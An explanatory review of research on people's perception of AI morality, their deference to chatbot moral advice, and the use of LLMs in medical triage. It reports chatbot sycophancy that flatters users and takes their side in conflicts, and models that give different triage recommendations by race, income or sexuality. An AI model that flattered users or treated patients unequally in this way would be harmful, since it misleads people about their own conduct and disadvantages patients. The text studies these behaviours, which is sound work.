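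People who rated chatbots higher on agency also tended to rate them higher on morality, with a standardised coefficient of 0.28. Those who found chatbots more human-like or lifelike gave higher ratings for agency. People who rated chatbots as more likeable or intelligent also rated them as more moral, but not as more independent or intentional. A person can apparently think a chatbot is good at telling right from wrong without thinking it has a will of its own.

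All these associations were small, and the survey can't show what caused them because participants answered all the questions at once. Liew and colleagues write that agency "fully mediates" the link between lifelikeness and morality, which suggests that lifelike chatbots seem more independent and therefore more moral. But someone who already thought that chatbots gave good moral advice might have described them as more independent for that reason, and general enthusiasm for AI could have raised all the ratings. Participants also rated chatbots in general, without talking to one during the study.

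People may not need much confidence in chatbots to use them. In the background questions, 53.7% of participants said they used one for personal advice, but only 19.5% were confident or very confident in chatbots. They may treat the advice as one opinion among several, or ask a chatbot because it is available at any hour.

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in China on the effect of a chatbot's manner. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people chat with an AI about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was warm and used emojis with some people, and was formal and efficient with others. It then responded to a moral dilemma involving either a risk of death or some less serious harm. Its scripted answer was either utilitarian or based on a rule against causing harm.

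The chatbot's manner had little effect by itself. When the stakes were low, participants thought the warm chatbot had more capacity for moral emotions, such as concern for others, and they generally trusted it more. When lives were at stake, they thought the formal one had more agency and more capacity for moral emotions, especially if it gave the utilitarian answer. Zhang interprets this to mean that people want a chatbot's manner to suit the situation.

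Participants also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person to save several. Zhang suggests that they saw the utilitarian answer as concern for the people it would save. This is compatible with the British finding that people distrust advisers who recommend killing, because someone could think that an adviser cares about those people and still not trust it. The participants also came from different countries, and those in China were mostly young, urban and well educated, so the studies can't show whether culture explains any of the difference between their results.

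### Whether a smarter machine seems a better one

If people think machines lack the mind needed for morality, they might see a more intelligent machine as more qualified to make moral judgements. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies with 3,895 people, mostly in the UK. People did infer this from a machine's intelligence, and they inferred more than intelligence can justify.

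In one study, 362 people read about either a man, Tom, or an AI, OmegaAI. Both began with very low intelligence and became super-intelligent, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning. The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. Participants rated the character before and after the change on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average changes in ratings implied by the researchers' statistical models.

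| | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not significant) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Moral competence here meant understanding moral norms, predicting the effects of an action and explaining why it was right or wrong. A more intelligent agent could reasonably be expected to do these things better. Moral motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. Nothing in the story suggested that either character had started to care more about anyone, but participants still expected both characters' moral motivation to improve, and the AI's to improve about twice as much.

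OmegaAI's trust rating rose so much partly because it started low. Before the change, participants rated it 1.8 points less trustworthy than Tom, and afterwards they rated the two about equally. People may see an unintelligent AI as a faulty product, whereas an unintelligent person can still be honest and kind.

Myers and Everett contrast this inference with the **orthogonality thesis**, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If the thesis is correct, people cannot tell from a machine's capability alone whether it aims to help them. Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable models have tended to match people's moral judgements better, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. People could therefore be roughly right about today's models, though for the wrong reason, and badly wrong about a capable model without that training.

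In another of the studies, 365 people said directly how they thought the increase in intelligence would change Tom or OmegaAI. They expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Across all nine studies, the effect of intelligence on perceived danger was inconsistent, perhaps because a smarter machine seems both better intentioned and more capable of doing harm.

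Myers and Everett found that people also expected more intelligent humans to be more moral. This fits the suggestion that GPT-4's high intelligence ratings raised its other ratings in the comparison with students, though Myers and Everett's participants judged characters without reading any moral writing by them.

### When a good answer doesn't make a trusted adviser

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague's mistake. She might think its answer is excellent but still prefer to ask a senior nurse, who knows the ward and will be there tomorrow. If she follows the chatbot's advice and it turns out badly, she might blame herself or the company that made the chatbot, and never consider whether the chatbot did anything wrong. She would then have rated the chatbot's answer highly while trusting the chatbot less than the senior nurse and not treating it as a moral agent.

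In Meincke and colleagues' study, readers who didn't know the source found GPT-4's advice at least as useful as Appiah's. But most people who had seen no advice said they would prefer a human expert. A model can therefore pass a blind comparative test without being most people's preferred adviser.

It is less certain that trusting a chatbot is separate from seeing it as an agent. Liew and colleagues' participants could see a chatbot as intelligent and moral without seeing it as independent, which suggests that people might trust one as they would a good reference book. But perceptions of lifelikeness, agency and morality were also associated, so people who talk to a lifelike chatbot every day may begin to see it as an agent.

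Blame would be the best way to tell these attitudes apart, but the studies provide little evidence about it. Myers and Everett asked participants how much they would blame a person who followed the advice, not how much they would blame the adviser. Participants blamed that person more when the adviser was an AI, perhaps because they thought consulting one was careless or that an AI couldn't share the responsibility.

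To separate these explanations, researchers could show people advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and ask how good it is and whether they would consult the same adviser again. They could then reveal that the advice led to harm and ask people to divide 100 points of blame between the person who followed it, the adviser and, for an AI, the company that built it. If people rated an AI's advice highly and would consult it again, but gave nearly all the blame to the user and the company, they would be treating it as a trusted tool. If they gave the AI as much blame as a human adviser received, they would be treating it as a moral agent.

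## Do people defer to AI moral advice?

People often shift their moral judgements towards an AI's advice, though the shifts were modest in experiments on everyday cases. A recommendation without reasons seems to sway people about as much as one with reasons. We would expect this if they were deferring to the AI, but the experiments haven't ruled out other explanations.

Suppose someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. A chatbot recommends selling it online, and the seller comes to agree. The seller may have deferred to the chatbot or found a good reason in its reply.

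Experimenters can test whether people defer to AI moral advice by changing one thing at a time. They can attribute the same advice to a chatbot or a human expert, or let people watch the adviser do well or badly beforehand. People who defer normally do so because they trust the adviser, so these changes should affect how much they follow the advice, even though the reasons given are just as good. Experimenters can also remove the reasons and keep the recommendation. If the recommendation influences people just as much alone, they probably weren't responding to the reasons.

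### ChatGPT and the trolley dilemmas

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the first public version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked several times, in slightly different words, two weeks after its release. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it.

The researchers then gave Americans one of the two trolley dilemmas, the switch or the bridge. Each person read one of ChatGPT's answers before judging the case. Half the groups read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and the rest that it came from a moral adviser.

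In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), the advice changed people's judgements in both dilemmas. In the bridge dilemma, 63% of people thought it was right to push the stranger when ChatGPT recommended it, compared with 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. For the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. The researchers describe the effect as almost the same for both sources, but the gap was 55 points for the moral adviser and 38 for ChatGPT, a difference that only just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054).

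The true effect may be smaller than these figures. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who ignored the advice would be more likely to forget it, so this rule probably excluded many of those the advice hadn't influenced. Registering the rule in advance kept the researchers from choosing exclusions to suit the results, but it doesn't remove this bias.

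### Whether people noticed the influence

Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and that figure could be roughly right. In the bridge dilemma, the 38-point gap means that at least 38 in every 100 people would have given whichever answer ChatGPT recommended. About half of them would have received advice that matched the answer they would have given anyway, so the advice needs to have changed only about 19 answers in 100.

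The answers people thought they would have given without the advice are better evidence. If people could have set the advice aside, these answers should have been similar whether ChatGPT advised them to push or not to push. Instead, they differed according to the advice, and with ChatGPT the difference was about as large as in people's real answers. People seem to have mistaken the advice for their own opinion.

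They were less confident about the other participants. Only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgement without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical.

### Advice compared with no advice

Krügel and colleagues had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice, so their results can't show which advice changed people's judgements. Ikeda (2024) included such a group in a study in Japan, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*. Without advice, 50.5% of 111 people approved of using the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing someone off the bridge. Another 1,814 people then read advice from GPT-4 about one of four decisions and were told it came from either ChatGPT or an expert.

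The advice swayed people in both directions in the switch dilemma, but it had no detectable effect in the bridge dilemma, whichever source Ikeda said it came from. Each group had only about 110 people, but that is enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the American experiment.

Ikeda suggests that judgements based on strong negative emotions are harder to influence. This can't fully explain the gap, because the Americans faced much the same unpleasant choice and often followed the advice. The studies also differed in country and in the wording of the advice, and Krügel and colleagues' exclusions may have widened the gap further. Their bridge figures are therefore a poor guide to how strongly chatbots influence moral judgement in general.

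AI advice does have some influence in other countries. According to a summary of *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), the 6,896 participants in 12 countries trusted human advisers more than AI advisers but still moved their judgements towards an AI's advice. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff used nine sacrificial dilemmas of varying difficulty and found that AI advice influenced decisions about as much as human advice.

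### A laptop, an uncle and a philosopher

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three UK studies that used everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests, including the one about the laptop. People are more likely to face such conflicts than to have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge.

In the first, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice from GPT-4o. The selfish advice about the laptop said that $300 was a fair market price, that the extra $100 could pay for education or new equipment, and that the uncle would understand. The altruistic advice said that keeping the promise would strengthen the relationship and show integrity. Some participants thought the advice came from GPT-4o, while others thought it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy.

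Participants answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to +50 (the altruistic one). Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read altruistic advice. It made no detectable difference whether the advice came from GPT-4o or the philosopher, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The estimated difference between the two advisers' effects was about 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval running from roughly 13 points in one direction to 9 in the other. The study was therefore too small to rule out a difference as large as the effect of the advice itself, so it isn't strong evidence that the two advisers were equally persuasive.

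### An adviser that recommends potted plants

The second study is more convincing. Its 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about selling a used car, along with some others. They then tried out "AdviceAI", supposedly an experimental system that the researchers wanted to improve. It was really GPT-4o, secretly instructed to be either very useful or useless.

Participants asked AdviceAI two questions of their own. One person asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, and the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to +50, participants rated the useless version's advice −33 and the useful version's +38. After one more piece of advice, they returned to the laptop or car case, and AdviceAI gave them the same sensible-sounding paragraph that GPT-4o had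 written for the first study.

The table shows how far people's answers moved, calculated from the researchers' statistical model. Positive numbers are shifts towards the altruistic option.

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 |

The selfish advice was just as effective from an adviser with a record of talking nonsense. The gap between the two kinds of advice was about 24 points for the useful adviser and 29 for the useless one. Allowing for chance, the useless adviser's gap could have been anywhere from about 5 points smaller than the useful adviser's to 15 points larger, so its bad record can't have reduced its influence by much. Selfish advice may have had the larger effect because people started out fairly altruistic and so had more room to become selfish.

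Participants remembered the earlier nonsense, trusted the useless AdviceAI less and were less willing to follow it, but their answers still shifted. Their average rating of its advice also rose from −33 to about zero by the end. They may have judged the last paragraph separately from the earlier ones, or thought that the system had started working properly. The advice might also have seemed better than usual because it followed the text about potted plants.

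Krügel's group had reported a similar result in *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023), where an AI adviser based on the judgements of convicted criminals was as influential as a human one.

The effect may not be the same size for other everyday choices. Landes and colleagues picked the laptop and car dilemmas because advice credited to an AI had worked in both in the first study, where it made a significant difference in only three of the six dilemmas.

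### The recommendation without the reasons

If an adviser's record hardly matters, people may be responding to the reasons it gives. Landes and colleagues tested this in their third study, with 663 people. This time, AdviceAI was always useful in the practice questions and always recommended the selfish option at the end. It gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. In the version without reasons, it recommended selling the laptop for more money and then restated the situation, so that all three replies were about the same length. In the absurd version, it claimed that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

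| Reasons for the selfish option | Average change in people's answers |
|---|---|
| Good | About −10 |
| None | −6.9 |
| Absurd | +6.9 |

The good reasons came from the first study. The −10 is calculated from the averages that Landes and colleagues report. They found no significant difference between giving good reasons and giving none, and concluded that people were deferring to the recommendation. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction.

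The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there was no difference, as with a pass in a comparative moral Turing test. Good reasons moved people about 3 points further than no reasons, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7, so they may have added nothing or doubled the effect. The researchers can say that a recommendation works without reasons, but not that reasons are useless.

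The effect was also small in practical terms. Across the two groups, one given good reasons and the other none, the average answer moved from 25 to 17. People were less sure about the altruistic option after reading the advice, but on average they still preferred it.

### A second experiment without reasons

Krügel and colleagues ran their own test in May 2023 and published it as *Justification optional* (2026). They reused the bridge dilemma and two of ChatGPT's original answers, one for pushing the stranger and one against. For half the groups, they deleted the argument and kept the sentence containing the advice. The analysis covered the 1,269 people who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice.

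| Adviser and advice | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

These results agree with the laptop study and are stronger evidence that reasons made little difference. Recommendations without reasons had slightly larger effects than those with reasons, whichever adviser gave them. With both advisers combined, reasons could have widened the average gap by at most about 3 points, allowing for chance. However, the replies without reasons were shorter, a difference that Landes and colleagues avoided by adding neutral text.

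Krügel and colleagues report that people rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it didn't (3.29). In the laptop study, people also said that good reasons had made them rethink their answers more. People could therefore give a chatbot credit for reasons that did little to change their minds.

Krügel and colleagues think people accept advice because a dilemma is unpleasant and advice offers a way out. Ikeda found that advice had more influence on people who generally find decisions difficult, and that its influence was unrelated to people's trust in AI. Both findings fit this explanation. But people also moved towards the advice when deciding who gets a laptop, which isn't very distressing.

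They also suggest that people justify their choice afterwards. People who followed the advice rated it as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT (4.31) than from a moral adviser (3.79), although the words were identical. On this account, people who couldn't appeal to ChatGPT's authority told themselves that its argument was good. But they may just have expected less of a chatbot and been impressed that it could argue at all.

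### Whether advice only has to look good enough

Landes and colleagues propose that people check moral advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, give it some weight. They compare this to running code from a chatbot after a quick look. On this account, the useless adviser's last paragraph passed the check because it contained nothing strange, while the advice involving squirrels failed.

This explains why adding good reasons made so little difference, since a plain recommendation was already good enough. It doesn't fully explain why absurd reasons pushed people the other way, because someone who rejects advice should keep their original answer. Perhaps people assumed these were the best reasons for selling online and concluded that the case for it was weak. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted the reversal, and they advise caution about it.

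People might also have supplied the reasons themselves. The reason to sell the laptop online is obviously the extra $100, and the version without reasons drew attention to it by repeating both prices. Similarly, people facing the trolley dilemma already know that five lives are more than one. A recommendation might prompt them to reconsider something they had dismissed, and they would then be changing their minds for a reason. The absurd reply could have distracted them from doing this.

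To test this, researchers could use a case in which people can't easily guess the reason. Suppose the adviser knows, but the seller doesn't, that the uncle needs the laptop for a job application. If "sell it to your uncle" is as persuasive alone as with that explanation, people are probably deferring. If the explanation makes the advice much more persuasive, the laptop study may have found no clear benefit from reasons because its participants had already thought of them.

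**Anchoring** is people's tendency to move a judgement towards a value they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. The advice didn't give a position on the slider, but it clearly pointed to one end. Simple anchoring can't explain the whole pattern, because the absurd reply pointed to the same end and people moved away from it. It might explain part of the shift after an ordinary recommendation. Researchers could measure that part by telling some participants that a coin toss had picked the recommendation.

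Participants may have been trying to do what the researchers wanted, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. In the second and third studies, people answered a question, received advice about it and then saw the same question again, so many could have guessed that the researchers were looking for a change. Compliance could even explain the result with the squirrels, since participants wouldn't have thought that the researchers expected them to agree. Most participants in the third study said that the AI hadn't affected their answers, which counts against deliberate compliance, though people aren't always aware of going along with something.

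Neither series of experiments tested real behaviour or whether the effect lasted. A better test would have real stakes, such as a bonus that participants could keep or share with a stranger after an AI recommends keeping it all. A week later, an apparently unrelated team could ask them to make a similar decision. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effect would soon fade if people were responding to the recommendation alone, whereas conversations with ChatGPT weakened belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

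A shift towards a recommendation can also combine deference and reasoning. The laptop seller might give some weight to the money and some to an apparently sensible adviser's recommendation to take it. Landes and colleagues count this as partial deference. An average shift of 7 points can't show whether most participants deferred a little or a few deferred completely while the others ignored the advice.

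### How often people ask

In these experiments, the researchers chose the question and everyone received advice. The importance of deference outside the laboratory depends partly on how often people ask a chatbot for moral guidance, which nobody has measured well.

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. According to *Anthropic Analyzed 1M Claude Chats*, about 6% of the conversations were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to quit a job or move to another country. Of these requests, 27% concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

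None of these categories isolates moral questions. Whether to move a parent into a care home could count as a question about health or money, and many career questions have nothing to do with right and wrong. Relationship questions probably include many quarrels and broken promises, but they make up only about one conversation in 140. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, even that share would be a lot of advice.

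Surveys that ask whether people have *ever* done this give much higher figures. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite surveys in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from an AI, and almost a third of US teenagers had used one instead of a person for serious conversations. Both kinds of figure can be right, because someone may ask a chatbot about a break-up once and use it for homework every day.

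### When the advice is that the user is right

People who describe their own quarrels to a chatbot usually give only their side. The laptop seller might write that the uncle is well off and never seemed very interested anyway. A chatbot that simply agrees is **sycophantic**, meaning it flatters users or takes their side more than the facts justify.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The models approved of what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

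Sycophantic advice also affected what people intended to do. In one experiment, 800 Americans discussed a past conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had set up the AI to either endorse or disapprove of what the person had done. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

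The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined being in somebody else's conflict. They also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement. These messages are closer to real behaviour than ratings are, but participants didn't have to send them to a real person.

In the experiments, people responded differently when told they were right than when told they were wrong. The results can't show how much of that difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise, because there was no neutral advice for comparison. The researchers left it out after finding that people often took neutral replies as approval. The size of each effect matters to anyone deciding whether to consult a chatbot, since the alternative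 may be talking to nobody.

Labelling advice as coming from an AI again did little to reduce its influence. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, people rated advice less favourably when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgements just as much. Knowing that chatbots flatter people may not help much either. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users are already aware of it (Stanford University, 2026).

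A seller who defers to the chatbot about the laptop adopts its view in place of their own, whereas a flattered user becomes more certain of a view they already held. Flattered users may still be relying on the chatbot's authority, because endorsement had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person less often, so users may have missed a reason to apologise that a friend would have pointed out.

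People rated the flattering advice higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings could therefore make it worse at helping people settle quarrels.

But companies can reduce sycophancy. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations it studied, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. After Anthropic changed the training, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6. These figures come from an automatic classifier that measured different behaviour from Cheng and colleagues' tests, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

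### From one reply to many conversations

If people give weight to bare recommendations, the direction of a chatbot's advice matters as well as its quality. ChatGPT's contradictory answers about the trolley dilemmas in 2022 would have pushed users in different directions, whereas a model with a consistent leaning would push them all the same way. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Krügel and colleagues later found that ChatGPT recognised the trolley dilemma and declined to take sides, but a chatbot is less likely to recognise a less familiar dilemma, such as one about an uncle and a laptop.

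Landes and colleagues suggest that a conversation might also move people further than four sentences of advice. They cite earlier research in which LLMs instructed to argue for a position increased support for bans on smoking and assault weapons. Their own participants discussed other problems with AdviceAI, but received only one reply about the laptop or the car and could not argue back. Someone who talks to a chatbot about the same problem for weeks might be persuaded more, or might notice more of its mistakes.

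## What can go wrong when AI makes moral choices in medical triage?

An AI that helps with triage can settle a moral question without anyone noticing, because the answer may be part of what looks like a technical setting. LLMs have also given patients different priority for reasons unrelated to their illness, such as race or occupation. A doctor who checks each recommendation will miss many of these differences, because they show up only across many patients.

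**Triage** means deciding which patients to treat first, or at all, when care is scarce. It began as a way of choosing among wounded soldiers on the battlefield (Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger, 2026, *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*), and the COVID-19 pandemic brought the same problem to civilian hospitals. According to *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, triage systems in different countries share the principle of putting the greater good first while balancing it against individual needs. Doctors who accept this principle can still disagree about how to measure the greater good.

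### One ventilator, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it.

| | Patient A, aged 70 | Patient B, aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the ventilator | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of survival with it | 80% | 90% |
| Years left to live if saved | 10 | 50 |
| Expected lives saved by the ventilator | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected years of life saved | 5 | 15 |

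The ventilator raises A's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and B's by 30, so a hospital that wants to save the most lives should give it to A. A hospital that wants to save the most years of life should choose B, because the ventilator gives B an expected 15 more years (0.3 × 50) and A 5 (0.5 × 10). The hospital could also draw lots or treat whoever arrived first.

The hospital can't choose between these rules by predicting survival more accurately. If A's figures stay the same, the two rules disagree whenever the ventilator would raise B's chance of survival by between 10 and 50 points. If a better model showed that the true figure was 20 or 40, the hospital would be no closer to a decision. If the figure were 5, both rules would favour A, but the hospital still wouldn't know which rule to use for the next two patients.

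The moral choice can be hard to spot in a working system. Long-range predictions are unreliable, so an engineer might reasonably decide to count only the first five years after treatment. A then gains 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 years, and B gains 1.5, so a program designed to save years of life now picks A, the 70-year-old. It would pick B only if the limit were longer than about 17 years. The UK made a similar choice in 2018 by introducing a score for allocating donated livers that counts survival over five years. Critics have argued that this limit disadvantages younger patients.

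Engineers also choose what the program predicts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a system whose predictions reproduced existing health inequities because it used a stand-in variable based on cost. If a program estimates how ill people are from how much their care has cost, people who couldn't get care will look healthier than they are.

*How Will AI Shape the Future of Pandemic Response?* describes machine-learning models that predict which COVID-19 patients will need a ventilator, and suggests that such models can assess risk quickly and objectively. At best, that makes the first two rows of the table objective. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for evaluating ventilator allocation by simulation, so hospitals could at least see the effects of each rule before they need one.

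### Who LLMs would give a kidney to

An LLM asked to choose between two patients applies a mixture of rules that nobody wrote down. Researchers have to infer that mixture from the model's choices, and they have done this most thoroughly in studies of kidney allocation.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same cases that people had judged in earlier studies. The first set compared two patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption or number of dependants. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed with people less about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred the patient with fewer dependants.

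The second set combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems, and skin cancer in remission). The 289 people in the original survey generally put age ahead of drinking, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Under that rule, neither age nor health can make up for heavy drinking, and few people would accept it if a hospital announced it as policy.

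When one patient was better off on every count, people and models nearly always agreed, and more than 90% of people typically made the same choice. The models disagreed with the majority mostly in cases that researchers had designed to divide people. The models gave more weight than people did to the years a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had been waiting. A high overall agreement rate could come from easy cases in which nobody needed advice.

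The models in Dickerson and colleagues' study could also flip a coin, but they hardly ever did. A year later, some of the same researchers found almost the reverse in 12 newer models. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested seven of these both with and without extended reasoning. In the scenario, two patients needed the same kidney. Patient A had no unhealthy habits, while Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or taken drugs but had since quit. The model could give the kidney to either patient or leave the choice to chance.

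In the original human study, 67.6% of choices went to Patient A. Models using extended reasoning chose A only 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%, and most models nearly always left the choice to chance. Yet in a related set of cases, people and models gave almost identical ratings of the patient's responsibility for the habit (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5). The models rated allocating the kidney on that basis as much more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. In their written reasoning, they usually acknowledged that B was responsible but gave priority to equal treatment.

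This shouldn't count against the models. Many people think that a sick person's past behaviour shouldn't affect their treatment, and the fact that most people in a survey disagree doesn't make them wrong. The models also held B much less responsible when B couldn't easily have known that the habit was dangerous. That seems morally important, yet it barely changed people's answers.

A doctor could easily misread the model. Hosseini and colleagues point out that a doctor who sees it agree that a patient is responsible for an illness may expect its recommendation to follow from that. The choice of model also matters, because two hospitals with the same policy but different suppliers could treat the same two patients differently. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A almost every time, while GPT-5.4-mini gave it to B in about a fifth of cases, compared with only 3.2% of people.

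The researchers checked whether wording explained the contrast with the earlier study, but the newer models still chose chance when the option was to "flip a coin". The researchers attribute the contrast to differences between the cases. In the new study, the patients were identical apart from the habit, and its medical effects were the same for both, so a model that refused to count the habit had no other basis for choosing between them. Patients in the earlier study differed in age or family, which models were willing to count. The models had also changed between the studies. Either way, a model's choice of chance in one kind of case is a poor guide to what it will do in another.

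The newer models also mostly left the decision to chance in versions about lung cancer treatment and hip replacements. They chose A in 12% of the lung cases and 23% of the hip cases, compared with 16% of the kidney cases.

### How models compare with doctors

Early work on medical ethics was more general. In 2023, Rashid, Skelly and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Moral Competence Test, 50 times with GPT-3.5 and 50 with GPT-4 (*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, 2024). The test measures whether someone rates arguments by their moral quality, including arguments for the side they oppose. GPT-3.5 averaged 19.3 out of 100 and GPT-4 averaged 29.0, both of which count as medium. The only medical dilemma was about euthanasia, and the score doesn't depend on what the model would do, so the results are mostly of historical interest for triage.

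*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison with doctors so far. The researchers gave 12 models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, written with an LLM's help and then edited and vetted by doctors. The cases came from fields such as critical care, organ transplants and psychiatry, and only some involved scarce resources. Each offered two medically reasonable options that put values in conflict. For instance, holding a psychiatric patient against their will may protect them from harm but overrides their autonomy.

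The doctors often disagreed with each other. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. This makes a simple agreement rate hard to interpret, because when doctors split 55 to 45, even a model that chooses the majority option disagrees with 45% of them.

Chandak and colleagues therefore estimated how much weight each model and each doctor gave to four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the normal range for individual doctors. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) were further from the doctors' pooled priorities than 95% of individual doctors. These four models gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, whereas the doctors as a group gave it about 44%.

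Those percentages are less precise than they look. They depend on labels showing which values each option promotes or violates, and when other doctors relabelled the cases, the top value changed for half the models. The finding about which models were furthest from the doctors held up better. The panel was also a small group of volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals.

Individual models were very consistent. When Chandak and colleagues put each case to each model ten times, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases. Rewording the morally important sentences changed fewer than 9% of recommendations by three leading models, compared with 3% when the original text was repeated. These models were steadier than the general tests of moral verdicts might suggest. Reversing the moral content of those sentences changed 23% of recommendations. It is unclear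 whether the models should have changed more, since other facts in a case may still have favoured the original option.

Consistency can cause harm where doctors reasonably disagree. If doctors split 55 to 45 over a treatment, a patient who dislikes the first recommendation has a fair chance of getting a different one elsewhere. If every hospital uses the same model, the patient may get the same recommendation each time, and the minority view disappears from practice without anyone arguing against it. Chandak and colleagues found about as much variety among the 12 models as among the doctors, but a patient usually gets a recommendation only from the model the hospital bought.

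Models may also give patients more care than their condition calls for. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites a study in which commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude tended to make these "overcaring" errors. In ordinary practice, such errors mostly waste money, but in triage they use up a bed or a ventilator that someone else needs. The tendency isn't universal. In the paper's own experiment, both the models and most people gave low ratings to using one patient's organs to save several others.

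### When only the patient's background changes

Researchers can test for unequal treatment without agreeing on a moral theory. They give a model the same medical case twice, change only the patient's background, and see whether the recommendation changes.

In the largest such test, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, and that a patient's background sometimes affected how urgent they rated the case. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

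UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* explains that models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, mental health assessments were six to seven times as common. Invasive procedures carry risks, and someone who comes in with chest pain may not want a psychiatric assessment, so more care isn't necessarily better. Instructions designed to reduce bias helped in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

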